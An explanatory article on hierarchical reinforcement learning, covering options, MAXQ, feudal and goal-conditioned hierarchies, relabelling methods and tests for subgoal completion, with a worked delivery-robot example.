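# Breaking goals into subgoals and checkable states in reinforcement learning: what it gains and what it loses

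## What are goals, subgoals and checkable states?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agent may control a robot, play a video game or operate a web browser. Its designers usually have a particular goal, such as getting a parcel to the right desk, which may take hundreds of decisions to reach. Hierarchical reinforcement learning is a family of methods that add intermediate aims, called subgoals, often with a test for each one so that the agent or a person watching can tell when the agent has reached it.

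The *objective* is what the designers ultimately want the agent to achieve, however they specify it. A *subgoal* is an intermediate condition that the agent tries to bring about on its way to the objective. A *checkable state* is a state, or a set of states, for which a test can determine whether the agent is in it. Cognitive scientists use similar terms slightly differently. *A goal-centric outlook on learning* (Molinaro and Collins, 2023) defines goals as representations of future states that an agent is motivated to realize, and subgoals as states that predict a higher chance of success once the agent reaches them. The definition of a subgoal used here is broader because it includes subgoals that do not help the agent reach the objective.

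### The Markov decision process

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) defines it in terms that *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, still uses with small changes. At each time step t, the agent observes the *state* s of its environment and picks an *action* a. One step later, it receives a number, the *reward* r, and the environment is in a new state s′. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is the chance of reaching s′ after taking action a in state s. It depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

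A delivery robot must fetch a parcel in room A and bring it to a desk in room B. Two doors connect the rooms, and the floor is a grid of squares. The state consists of the robot's square, where the parcel is (on the floor, in the gripper or on the desk) and which doors are open. The robot has six actions: it can move one square north, south, east or west, pick up the parcel, or put it down. It starts at a charger in room A, five moves from the parcel. The north door is three moves from the parcel and nine from the desk, while the south door is six from the parcel and four from the desk. The best route therefore goes through the south door, and the whole delivery takes 5 + 1 + 10 + 1 = 17 actions, including the pick-up and the put-down. A task's *horizon* is the number of decisions between its start and the outcome used to judge it.

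A *policy*, written π(a | s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. The *return* is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

Gₜ = rₜ₊₁ + γ rₜ₊₂ + γ² rₜ₊₃ + …

The *discount* γ is a number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. The *value* of a state under a policy is the return that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy:

V(s) = E[ Gₜ | sₜ = s, π ] = E[ rₜ₊₁ + γ V(sₜ₊₁) | sₜ = s, π ]

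The right-hand form is a Bellman equation, which relates the value of each state to the values of the states that come next. Most learning and planning methods in the field use this relation. An optimal policy makes the value of every state as high as any policy can.

Suppose the robot earns a reward of 1 for putting the parcel on the desk and 0 for everything else, with γ = 0.9, and its moves never fail. The route through the south door earns the reward on the 17th action, so its value from the charger is 0.9¹⁶, or about 0.185. The route through the north door takes two more actions and has a value of about 0.150. The south door is the better choice only because of the discount, as the designer specified nothing about doors.

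### Three ways to give an agent an objective

A reward function, like the one just given for the robot, is the most general of the three in common use. It assigns a number to every step, so a designer can also subtract 0.01 each time the robot scrapes a door frame, so that learning trades off scrapes against speed. Standard theory assumes that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of some well-chosen reward. This assumption is called the reward hypothesis, and *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon, 2025) cites recent theoretical work suggesting that it does not hold for all meaningful goals.

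The second way is to name a set of goal states with a predicate, a function f that gives 1 for states that count as success and 0 for all others. For the robot, f(s) = 1 when the parcel lies on the desk in room B. Many states satisfy this, since the robot may stand anywhere afterwards and the doors may be open or shut. A learning algorithm still needs a reward, and *Safety Guaranteed Manipulation Based on Reinforcement Learning Planner and Model Predictive Control Actor* (2023) describes a standard way to build one from the predicate. The agent receives r = −[f(s) = 0], where the bracket equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if not, so the robot loses a point at every step until the parcel is on the desk. The predicate alone does not rank the two doors, because both routes end in a goal state, but the penalty ranks them by how many steps each route takes.

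The third way is a hierarchy of subgoals, each with a predicate of its own. For the robot it could run:

- f₁(s) = 1 when the robot holds the parcel;
- f₂(s) = 1 when the robot is in room B and holds the parcel;
- f₃(s) = 1 when the parcel lies on the desk.

A *high-level policy* picks the next subgoal, and a *low-level policy* chooses actions to reach it. A *flat agent* has a single policy that chooses primitive actions directly. The last predicate in the list restates the objective. The first two add the designer's belief about how to do the job. That belief was not in the reward function or the goal set, and it can be wrong or needlessly narrow. If the designer replaced f₂ with "the robot stands in the north doorway with the parcel", the robot could still deliver the parcel, but it would need at least 19 actions.

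A subgoal also needs its own reward if the low-level policy is to learn from it. Klissarov and colleagues separate this internal reward from the environment's reward. The robot can receive an internal reward for f₁ as soon as its gripper closes, while the environment gives no reward until the parcel reaches the desk. The test for a subgoal can also be graded instead of yes or no. Sutton and colleagues define a subgoal by choosing a subset of states and giving each a number for how desirable it is to stop there. The designer could, for example, score the south doorway at 1 and the north doorway at 0.5. With a discount of γ = 0.9 per move, the south doorway, six moves from the parcel, is worth 0.9⁶ × 1, or about 0.53, and the north doorway, three moves away, is worth 0.9³ × 0.5, or about 0.36. The robot would head south, but it could still use the north door if the south one were shut.

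### Why a distant reward is hard to learn from

A reward is *sparse* when almost every step earns the same uninformative amount. The first difficulty is that the agent has to succeed by chance before it can learn anything about success. The delivery robot has about 17 trillion possible sequences of 17 actions, and only a tiny fraction of them end with the parcel on the desk. Longer sequences sometimes succeed too, but a robot that chooses actions at random will mostly bump into walls and try to put down a parcel it isn't holding.

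*Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) gives a cleaner example. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 unless the row matches a target. Any target can be reached in at most n flips, but there are 2ⁿ states, which is more than a trillion at n = 40. Beyond that size, according to the paper, standard algorithms can be expected to fail because they will never experience any reward other than −1. The difficulty comes from the reward, since the task would be trivial for an agent that received one point for each correct bit.

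The second difficulty comes after a success. If the robot delivers its parcel by luck after 400 actions, it has to work out which of them mattered, which is the problem of credit assignment. One-step methods based on the Bellman equation do this slowly because they carry information back only one step at a time. Sutton and colleagues demonstrated this in a grid world of four rooms. Their planning method started with a guess of each state's value and recomputed all the values in repeated sweeps. When it used only single moves, the region of correct values grew outward from the goal by one cell per sweep. At that rate, the delivery robot's starting state would need 17 sweeps to get a value above zero. Discounting makes the problem worse as tasks get longer. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the 200th action is worth less than a billionth at the start, which is too small to distinguish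 from the errors in any learned estimate. A discount closer to 1 preserves more of the signal, but the agent still has to find the reward and trace it back.

Subgoals shorten both searches. The robot's first subgoal, holding the parcel, is six actions from the charger, and there are only 46,656 sequences of six actions. Once the robot can do that reliably, it can start looking for room B with the parcel already in its gripper. A designer can instead reward the agent for getting closer to the target, which in the bit-flipping task means a penalty equal to the squared distance from it. *Hindsight Experience Replay* proposes another alternative, in which the agent learns from its failures by relabelling them. After a failed attempt, the algorithm stores the experience a second time as though the state where the agent ended up had been the goal. A run in which the robot drops the parcel in the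 south doorway then becomes a successful example of carrying a parcel there.

*Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that relabelling copes with 50 bits, where a competing method made no progress. In the same experiments, its performance dropped drastically on a continuous navigation task as the number of dimensions rose. Anyone who credits a hierarchy with solving a sparse-reward problem should therefore compare it with a flat agent that relabels, not just one that never sees a reward.

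### Checkable, readable, reusable

"The robot holds the parcel" is a good subgoal because a sensor in the gripper can test it, any onlooker can understand it, and it will come up again in every other fetching task. A subgoal can have any one of these properties without the other two.

A program can check some subgoals that people can't interpret. In many recent systems the high-level policy sets a *latent subgoal*, a vector of learned numbers, and the program counts the subgoal as reached when its encoding of the present state is close enough to that vector. This test is automatic and precise, but no person can read the vector, and the same numbers may stand for something else if the designers retrain the network on another task. Klissarov and colleagues describe methods in which a latent variable identifies each skill. Training ensures only that different values go with distinguishable behaviours,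 so the behaviours need not match anything a person could name. Their survey therefore treats interpretability as a benefit of some hierarchical methods and not of all. Within an agent, too, one part may be able to check a subgoal that another part can't yet interpret. *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) describes a hierarchy in which each manager needs a test for whether its orders have been fulfilled, but the sub-manager below it starts with no information about what an order means and learns through reward how to satisfy it.

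Other subgoals are readable but can't be checked or reused. Any colleague of Mrs Novak would understand "Leave the parcel where Mrs Novak would like it today", but the robot has no sensor that can tell whether it has done this, and the subgoal won't be useful tomorrow or with another recipient.

A skill can also be reusable without having a name or a state that marks its completion. Designers sometimes let a skill run for a fixed number of steps and then stop, whatever state it has reached. For example, a ten-step movement that happens to steady a robot's gripper could help in dozens of tasks.

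Real systems often have two of the properties. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) is about language models that operate websites. In one example, the user's request is "Check out my todos". The agent writes a checklist of four subgoals, reads back through the log of its own actions, and records its progress as [1,1,0,0], meaning that the first two subgoals are done and the last two are not. A person can understand every subgoal, and at least one can be tested exactly, by checking whether the browser is at the address of the to-do page. But that subgoal refers to one page of one website, so the agent would have to write a new one for a site with different addresses.

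The distinction affects what an experiment can prove. If a robot with latent subgoals learns to deliver in half the time, that is evidence about learning speed, not about whether a supervisor could follow what the robot is doing. Similarly, a readable checklist doesn't prove that the skills behind it will work in another building. *MIRA* (2026), a paper on agents that draw limited guidance from language models, notes that early work used explicit or learned states as subgoals, while recent work has explored abstract ones that capture "semantic or latent-level progress". A person can describe semantic progress but usually not latent progress.

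### Historical background

Testable conditions came to reinforcement learning from automated planning. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, applied theorem proving to problem solving. A goal in STRIPS is a logical formula, such as "some box is at place b", and each action has a precondition that must hold before it can be used, plus lists of the facts it adds and deletes. Sacerdoti (1974), in *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces*, modified STRIPS to plan at successively finer levels of detail. In *The Nonlinear Nature of Plans* (1975), he represented a plan as a partial order, so that the planner need not decide too early which subgoal comes first. *Introduction to AI Planning* (2024) traces hierarchical task networks back to NOAH, a planner from 1975. A hierarchical task network planner starts with compound tasks and replaces each with smaller ones until only directly executable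 tasks remain. *But It Was True When I Checked* (2026) deals with the case where a precondition holds when the planner tests it but no longer holds when the first action runs. The SHOP2 planner avoids this because, after breaking up a task, it continues within that task until it has executed an action.

These planners need a description of what every action does, whereas a reinforcement learning agent can find out by trying. Dayan and Hinton applied hierarchy to reinforcement learning in a maze divided into ever smaller regions, where a manager for each region orders the level below to move to a neighbouring region or search the present one. A manager rewards the level below for carrying out an order even when the order was a mistake, so the lower levels can become competent before the system has found the goal. In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, the system was slower than a flat learner at first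 and much faster later, though Dayan and Hinton warned that they had made little effort to tune either. Around 2000, two frameworks gave the field most of its present vocabulary. Sutton and colleagues introduced *options*, which are actions extended over time, each with a set of starting states, a policy and a termination condition. Dietterich's MAXQ method splits a task into subtasks, and *State Abstraction in MAXQ Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* defines each subtask by a termination predicate on states and a set of permitted actions. The worked example in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* has the same structure as the delivery robot's job, with a taxi that must pick up a passenger at one place and drop the passenger off at another.

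## How does an agent learn and act through a hierarchy of subgoals?

A flat agent makes one decision per step and can learn from what happens one step later. An agent with subgoals also needs a rule for when to stop pursuing a subgoal and a way to estimate the value of a subgoal that took many actions to reach. Researchers have developed three main designs. In the options framework, the designer usually supplies finished skills and the agent learns when to use each one. In MAXQ, the designer supplies a tree of subtasks and the agent learns how to carry them out. In a goal-conditioned hierarchy, a high-level policy produces its own target states and a low-level policy learns to reach them.

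### Options

Sutton and colleagues designed options to resemble ordinary actions as closely as possible, so that existing learning methods would need little change. An option has three parts. The *initiation set* I contains the states in which the agent may start the option. The policy π chooses actions while the option runs. The *termination condition* β gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there. The delivery robot could have an option called "fetch":

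- I: the robot is in room A with an empty gripper, and the parcel is on the floor;
- π: take a shortest path to the parcel, then pick it up;
- β: 1 if the robot holds the parcel or has left room A, and 0 otherwise.

Three more options would cover the rest of the job. "South" carries the parcel to the south doorway, "north" carries it to the north doorway, and "deliver" carries it from either doorway to the desk and puts it down. An ordinary action can be treated as an option that always stops after one step, so the agent can choose from both long options and single actions.

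A termination condition that depends only on the current state can't include a time limit. Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow π and β to depend on everything that has happened since the option began. The robot could then give up on a stuck door after twenty pushes.

The basic way to execute options is *call-and-return*. The high-level policy picks an option that is available in the current state. That option chooses every action until its termination condition stops it, and then the high-level policy chooses again. On the best route, the robot's high-level policy makes three decisions. It picks the options "fetch", "south" and "deliver", which last six, six and five actions. A flat agent makes 17 decisions on the same route.

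Because of this commitment, a robot following strict call-and-return keeps heading for the south door even if someone shuts it on the way, although Sutton and colleagues also describe a way to interrupt an option when a better choice appears. The commitment also means that the robot's state alone no longer determines its next action. On the same square with the same parcel in its gripper, the robot moves differently under "north" than under "south", so predicting its next move requires knowing which option is running.

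Sutton and colleagues prove that a Markov decision process with a fixed set of options, each run to its end, is a *semi-Markov decision process*, a model in which actions take varying lengths of time. A standard learning method, Q-learning, already had a version for such processes. It keeps an estimate Q(s, o) of the return from starting option o in state s, and updates it each time an option ends:

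Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α [ r + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o) ]

Here k is the number of steps the option lasted, s′ is the state where it stopped, and r is the reward collected along the way, discounted back to the start of the option. The maximum is over the options o′ available in s′. The step size α, between 0 and 1, controls how far the estimate moves towards the new evidence.

In the robot example, the exponent in γᵏ makes an option worth less the longer it takes. The reward for putting the parcel on the desk is 1 and γ = 0.9, as before. From the south doorway, "deliver" earns the reward on its fifth action, so it is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. From the parcel's square, "south" earns nothing itself and lasts six steps, so it is worth 0 + 0.9⁶ × 0.656, or about 0.349. "North" lasts only three steps, but it ends in a doorway from which "deliver" takes ten actions and is worth 0.387. That makes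 "north" worth 0.9³ × 0.387, or about 0.282, so the robot learns to prefer "south". At the charger, "fetch" is worth 0.9⁶ × 0.349, or about 0.185, which is exactly the value of the 17-action route for a flat agent. If the rule used γ instead of γᵏ, an option that wandered around room A for 60 moves before reaching the south doorway would be worth as much as one that went straight there.

These are the values after learning. At the start, all the estimates are zero, and the first delivery changes only the estimate for "deliver". The second delivery changes the estimate for "south". With α = 0.5 and the value of "deliver" already correct, that estimate would rise from 0 to 0.174. Credit reaches "fetch" on the third delivery, whereas a one-step flat learner would need 17. This comparison overstates the advantage of options, though, because it assumes that all four already work.

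An agent that plans with options needs a model of each one, which combines where the option ends with how long it takes. Suppose the floor is slippery and "south" takes six steps half the time and eight steps otherwise. The planner multiplies the value of the south doorway by 0.5 × 0.9⁶ + 0.5 × 0.9⁸, or about 0.481, without considering the individual moves. The agent's learned estimates of option values converge to the best values that the given options allow, under conditions similar to those for ordinary Q-learning.

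### MAXQ

In the simple form of the options framework, the designer has to write a complete policy for every option. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* notes that these policies can be difficult to program in real problems, and its method requires less from the designer. For each subtask, the designer specifies a test for when it is over, the actions and smaller subtasks it may use, and a *pseudo-reward*, which scores the states in which the subtask can end. The learning algorithm then finds the policy. In practice, Dietterich gave a pseudo-reward of 0 to end states that achieved the subtask's goal and a fixed penalty, such as −100, to all others.

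For the delivery robot, the designer could write a top-level task, Job, that can call Fetch and Deliver. Fetch can call Navigate(parcel) and the pick-up action, while Deliver can call Navigate(desk) and the put-down action. Navigate(t) is a single subtask that takes a target t and can use only the four moves. Fetch and Deliver can therefore both use what the robot learns about getting around.

The robot uses a stack to execute this hierarchy, as a computer does to run nested subroutines. When the robot leaves the charger, the stack holds Job, Fetch and Navigate(parcel), with a primitive move such as "north" on top. The robot makes the move and takes it off the stack. It then removes any subtask that has ended and uses the subtask now on top to choose what to do next.

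MAXQ gets its name from the way it splits up values. Let i be a task, s the current state and a one of the actions or subtasks that i may choose. Then:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

V(a, s) is the expected reward collected while a runs. C(i, s, a), the *completion function*, is the expected reward collected while finishing i after a ends. For a primitive action, V is the expected reward of that one step. For a subtask, V is the Q value of the action or subtask its policy would choose, so the equation applies again one level down.

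Suppose the robot now loses one point for every action and there is no discount. Fetching the parcel takes six actions from the charger, so V(Fetch, charger) = −6. Carrying it to the desk and putting it down takes eleven more, so C(Job, charger, Fetch) = −11, and choosing to fetch is worth −17. The −6 breaks down further:

| Task i | Choice a | V(a, s) | C(i, s, a) | Q(i, s, a) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
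| Navigate(parcel) | first move | −1 | −4 | −5 |
| Fetch | Navigate(parcel) | −5 | −1 | −6 |
| Job | Fetch | −6 | −11 | −17 |

If someone moves the desk two squares closer to the south door, the rest of the job takes nine actions, and choosing to fetch is worth −6 − 9 = −15. Only the last row of the table changes, and everything the robot has learned about fetching is still correct.

A flat agent can't separate its knowledge this way. Its estimate for the first move from the charger covers the whole future, so it is −17 with the desk in one place and −15 with the desk in the other, even though the right first move is the same. If the desk can be in ten places, the flat agent has to learn ten numbers for that move. In MAXQ, the numbers inside Fetch don't depend on the desk, so the designer can leave the desk's position out of the state that Fetch uses. The state for Navigate can also leave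 out whether the robot is carrying anything.

Dietterich counted the values an agent must store for a taxi task on a grid of 25 squares, with four places where passengers get on and off. The task has 500 states and six actions, so a flat table needs 3,000 values. MAXQ on its own needs 14,000 because it stores separate values for each subtask. Removing the information that is irrelevant to each subtask cuts the total to 632. Most of the saving is in the navigation subtask, where the passenger's position and destination are irrelevant and the table shrinks from 8,000 values to 400.

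The robot also needs to store fewer numbers when a subtask always ends in the same state. Fetch always ends with the robot on the parcel's original square and the parcel in its gripper, so the remaining cost is 11 wherever the robot started, and one number is enough for all starting squares. This works only without a discount. At γ = 0.9, the later costs would be multiplied by 0.9⁶ when the robot starts at the charger and by 0.9² when it starts next to the parcel, so the robot would need a different number for each distance from the parcel.

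These simplifications also fail when a subtask's rewards depend on something left out of its table. Suppose the robot's battery can run flat, ending the attempt with a penalty of 20 points. The penalty arrives during an ordinary move inside Navigate, and a Navigate table that leaves out the battery cannot predict it consistently. Dietterich had the same problem with a taxi that could run out of fuel, and he called it the *hierarchical credit assignment problem*. He solved it by having the designer split the reward by hand. In the robot's case, Navigate's reward would include only the penalties for moves, and the battery penalty would go to Job, which decides whether to recharge.

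The learning rule resembles the one for options. When a subtask ends after N steps in state s′, its parent updates the completion estimate:

C(i, s, a) ← (1 − α) C(i, s, a) + α γᴺ V(i, s′)

The full algorithm keeps a second completion estimate that includes the pseudo-rewards. Fetch uses it to choose its own actions, so the robot learns not to leave room A without the parcel. Job uses the estimate without pseudo-rewards, because the −100 is used only to train Fetch and is not part of the robot's actual reward. The algorithm converges to a recursively optimal policy, meaning that each subtask's policy is the best one for its own rewards and pseudo-rewards, given how its own subtasks behave.

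### Subgoals as target states

Options and MAXQ both give the agent a fixed set of skills or subtasks to choose from. In 2016, Kulkarni and colleagues proposed a two-level agent that still has a list of subgoals but doesn't need a separate policy for each. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Rafati and Noelle, 2018) describes how it works on a task much like the robot's, in which an agent has to find a key in one of four rooms and take it to a car. The high-level policy picks a subgoal from a list of doorways, the key and the car. A single low-level policy takes the subgoal and the state as inputs and acts until the agent reaches the subgoal or the episode ends. The environment gives 10 points for the key and 100 for reaching the car with it. The low-level policy learns from an internal reward for reaching the current subgoal, so what it learns about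 one doorway can help with another.

Once the subgoal is an input, it need not come from a list. Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the managers of Dayan and Hinton's feudal system to neural networks that learn from video-game screens. Their agent has two parts, a Manager and a Worker. The Manager encodes the current screen as a vector of learned numbers, called the latent state, and outputs the direction in which this vector should move over the next c steps (c = 10 in the experiments). The Worker chooses every action. It adds up the Manager's last c directions, so the instructions it follows change gradually instead of jumping every ten steps.

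The Worker's internal reward is the average cosine similarity between the directions set over the last c steps and the changes in latent state that followed. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. The robot's floor plan can stand in for the latent space, with the south doorway two squares east and four squares south of the parcel. If the Manager sets the direction from the parcel to the doorway and the robot moves four squares south, the similarity is about 0.89. If the robot instead moves one square east and two south, the similarity is 1 even though it has covered only half the distance, because the reward measures heading and not arrival. Vezhnevets and colleagues chose directions because a Worker can follow a heading more reliably than it can reach an arbitrary point. The same direction can also be useful in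 many states, for instance when a submarine in a game has to surface for air.

The Manager learns only from the environment's reward. The update turns the Manager's direction towards the one in which the latent state moved if the agent does better than the Manager's value estimate predicted, and away from it if the agent does worse. Vezhnevets and colleagues could have trained the whole network as one piece by passing error signals from the Worker's actions back into the Manager, but they chose not to because the directions would then have become internal signals with no meaning as goals. They also left the constant term out of the layer through which the Worker receives its directions, since a constant would have allowed the Worker to ignore the Manager. They relaxed Dayan and Hinton's design by adding the environment's reward to the Worker's internal one.

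A separate reward for the lower level prevents a common failure in which the agent gains nothing from its hierarchy. Vezhnevets and colleagues report that agents which learn their options purely from the environment's reward tend to end up with either one option that does the whole task or a high-level policy that changes options at every step.

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a simpler form of goal in a method called HIRO. Every c steps, its high-level policy outputs a desired change in the quantities that the agent observes directly, such as the position of its body and the angles of its joints. For the robot with the parcel, the subgoal g could be "two east, four south". After each step, a fixed formula updates what remains of the subgoal, and the low-level policy loses reward equal to the remaining distance:

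gₜ₊₁ = sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁  and  rₜ = −‖sₜ + gₜ − sₜ₊₁‖

If the robot moves one square south, the subgoal becomes "two east, three south" and the reward is −√(2² + 3²), or about −3.6. If it moves one square north instead, the reward is about −5.4. The target is still the doorway, but its description changes with the robot's position. This reward is informative from the first step of training, before the robot has reached a subgoal or the high-level policy has learned anything about parcels. Distances between learned vectors, by contrast, are not very informative until the network has learned a good encoding.

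Nachum and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot on three navigation tasks. HIRO succeeded 99% of the time in a maze, 92% when the robot had to push a block out of its way, and 66% when it had to push a block into a gap to cross it. A version with goals in a learned space, as in FeUdal Networks, never succeeded at any of the tasks. The result supports using raw states as goals when the observations are a short list of positions. It is weaker evidence against FeUdal Networks as a whole, because the original code was not public and Nachum and colleagues approximated the method by modifying their own code. The original also worked from screen images, where the distance between two raw observations is a poor guide to progress.

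### When the same subgoal has changing effects

When both levels train together, the high-level policy's stored experience goes out of date as the low-level policy improves, a problem that a flat agent doesn't have. Suppose the robot's high-level policy sets a new subgoal every six steps. Early in training, the robot is standing where it picked up the parcel, and the subgoal is the south doorway. The low-level policy is still poor, so the robot bumps into a wall, wanders, and after six steps is in the north doorway. The agent stores the episode as "subgoal: south doorway; reward: none; result: north doorway". Thousands of attempts later, the low-level policy can reach the south doorway every time, but the high-level policy is still learning from a record in which that subgoal leads to the north doorway.

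The high-level policy treats each subgoal as an action. A Markov decision process assumes that an action's transition probabilities stay fixed, but a subgoal's change whenever the low-level policy improves. Researchers call this *non-stationarity*. Options with fixed policies don't have this problem. In MAXQ, a parent task does choose among subtasks whose policies are still changing. Dietterich's convergence proof works upwards from the primitive actions, showing that as the subtasks' policies converge, the transition probabilities for their parent do too. In a goal-conditioned hierarchy with neural networks, the low-level policy may never converge during training. Klissarov and colleagues still listed non-stationarity among the field's challenges in 2025.

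The difficulty is worst for agents that reuse old experience. An *on-policy* method learns only from what the current policies have just done, then discards the data. FeUdal Networks train this way, which limits how stale the data can get but takes many more interactions with the environment. An *off-policy* method stores past experience and learns from it repeatedly. HIRO's low-level policy can do this safely because moving a leg has the same physical effect as before and the agent can recompute the distance to any target, but its high-level policy needs the old records to be corrected first.

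HIRO corrects them by *relabelling*. It leaves the states, actions and rewards in a record as they were and changes only the subgoal. The new subgoal g̃ is the one that would make the current low-level policy most likely to repeat the recorded actions. For a policy μ with continuous actions, this means choosing the g̃ that minimizes

Σ ‖aᵢ − μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ)‖²

where aᵢ is the action in the record and μ(sᵢ, g̃ᵢ) is what the current low-level policy would do in the same state. An exact search over all possible subgoals would be too slow, so HIRO tries ten candidates. One is the original subgoal, another is the change of state that actually happened, and the other eight are random variations on that change. In the robot's record, the winner would probably be the north doorway. The record then becomes "subgoal: north doorway; reward: none; result: north doorway", which is true of the robot as it is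 now.

Without the correction, HIRO still did quite well on the easier tasks but significantly worse on the two that involve moving a block. Nachum and colleagues also tried to avoid the problem that the correction addresses by training the low-level policy for two million steps and then freezing it. On a task where the ant gathers apples in an open area, this beat the full method, which they took as a sign that relabelling could still improve. On the harder navigation tasks, freezing hurt performance because the low-level policy could no longer adapt to new parts of the environment.

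Hierarchical actor-critic, which Levy and colleagues published in its final form in 2019, uses hindsight instead, replacing the subgoal in the record with the state the agent actually reached. The high-level policy therefore trains as though the low-level policy always reached its subgoals, and this imagined low-level policy doesn't change during training. Each level also relabels its own goals after a failure, as in *Hindsight Experience Replay*.

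The two kinds of relabelling choose different subgoals when the low-level policy has a persistent fault. Suppose the robot always stops one square short of its target, and it has just stopped one square short of the south doorway. HIRO's method would tend to keep the doorway as the subgoal, since that instruction produces this behaviour. Hindsight would substitute the square where the robot stopped, even though setting that square as the subgoal would leave the robot two squares short of the doorway. Hindsight also trains the high-level policy only on subgoals that the agent has reached, so the policy never learns that some subgoals are out of reach. Hierarchical actor-critic therefore tests some subgoals by letting the low-level policy act without exploratory noise, and it penalizes the high-level policy if the agent still misses.

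*Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compares HIRO's kind of relabelling with hindsight relabelling on a U-shaped ant maze. Both learned faster than an agent without relabelling, and HIRO's kind did better than hindsight. The paper's own variant did slightly better still, but its final performance depended heavily on one tuning parameter. The curves average only five runs on a single maze, so they are stronger evidence for relabelling in general than for any ranking of the methods.

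HIQL, which Park and colleagues published in 2023, applies a similar idea to a fixed set of recordings, so it needs no new trials during training. Suppose the robot has a log of a thousand deliveries driven by people. HIQL first learns a single value function that estimates how far any state is from any goal. For each moment in the log, it then trains the high-level policy to output an encoding of the state the robot reached k steps later, with more weight on cases where those steps brought the robot closer to the final goal. The low-level policy learns to output the recorded action, with more weight on actions that brought the robot closer to that intermediate state. Every subgoal in training is a state the robot reached, and the log doesn't change as the low-level policy improves, so old records don't become misleading as they do for HIRO. The trained low-level policy may still fail to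 reach a subgoal when the robot makes new deliveries.

### What current methods keep

The basic arrangement has changed little. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) describes a typical goal-conditioned hierarchy as two levels. The high-level policy sets a subgoal every K steps and learns from the environment's reward, while the low-level policy receives an internal reward based on its distance from the subgoal. Zhang uses HIRO as one of the agents to improve. FeUdal Networks also still serve as a baseline, as in *HERAKLES* (2025), a paper on language-model agents. It keeps the ten-step horizon from 2017 and adds goal embeddings from a language model so that the agent can handle goals it didn't meet in training. The baseline's Manager has a discount of 0.999 and its Worker 0.99, following Vezhnevets and colleagues' suggestion that the upper level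 could look further ahead.

Zhang's main criticism of the older methods is about how they measure distance. Suppose the desk stands against the wall between the two rooms, and the robot is in room A on the other side of that wall. The desk is two squares away in a straight line but eight moves away through the south door. With HIRO's reward, the low-level policy gets a higher reward for staying against the wall than for heading to the door, at least for the first few steps.

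Zhang's method, G4RL, builds a graph of the states that the agent has visited and connects any two that followed one another. It then trains a network to give similar encodings to states with strong connections in the graph. The low-level policy earns extra reward when the encoding of its state matches that of the subgoal, so a subgoal just across a wall no longer counts as close. The high-level policy earns a bonus for choosing subgoals that are easy to reach from the current state. Zhang reports that adding the graph significantly improved HIRO and a related method on ant tasks, but roughly doubled the training time. Every connection in the graph is two-way, which suits a robot driving between rooms better than one pushing a block into a hole, but Zhang still reports gains in some tasks with moves that the agent can't undo.

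## How is the completion of a subgoal checked?

A test for whether the agent has reached a subgoal determines when an option stops, when a MAXQ subtask returns control to its parent, and when a low-level policy receives its internal reward. Klissarov and colleagues list such tests as a benefit of breaking up a task, because it is easier to see whether one segment is complete, which narrows the search for lower-level mistakes. But someone first has to turn a subgoal such as "the robot has fetched the parcel" into a test that a program can run after every action.

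### Four kinds of test

The strictest test is an exact predicate on the state of a simulator. The simulator stores every object's position, so the designer can write one line of code that compares the parcel's position with the gripper's. The result is always accurate about the state, but the designer may have chosen the wrong condition to check. *Symbolic Planning and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, by Illanes, Yan and colleagues, describes a simulated office where the program reports an event whenever the agent reaches the office. Visiting the office and delivering coffee to it produce the same event, so the event alone doesn't show whether the agent brought coffee.

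A robot that moves continuously will almost never stop at exactly the chosen point, so the designer picks a distance ε and counts the target g as reached when the robot's state s satisfies ‖s − g‖ < ε. Suppose the target is the middle of a doorway and the robot's motors can leave it 10 cm off. With ε = 5 cm, the robot often fails the test while standing in the doorway, but with ε = 1 m it can pass from the wrong side of the wall. If the state also includes joint angles, the designer has to decide how many centimetres count as much as one degree.

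In a learned space, ε no longer corresponds to any physical distance, so the designer has to tune it by trial and error. The network may also map a parcel in the gripper and a parcel just below it to almost the same encoding, and then no threshold separates success from failure. If the network is still training, the set of states within a fixed threshold changes as training continues.

A robot that sees only camera images needs a classifier trained on labelled examples, which someone has to supply. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, trained theirs on 2,000 episodes per environment, which came to 3.7 million interactions in a robotics task. The simulator supplied the labels, but a robot in a real building would have no such source. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy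 Environments*, trained simpler classifiers on 1,000 random episodes in an office simulation. They scored each classifier by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of real events it catches with the share of its reports that are correct. The average was 0.95 for picking up the mail but only 0.59 for stepping on a decoration, the one event the agent had to avoid.

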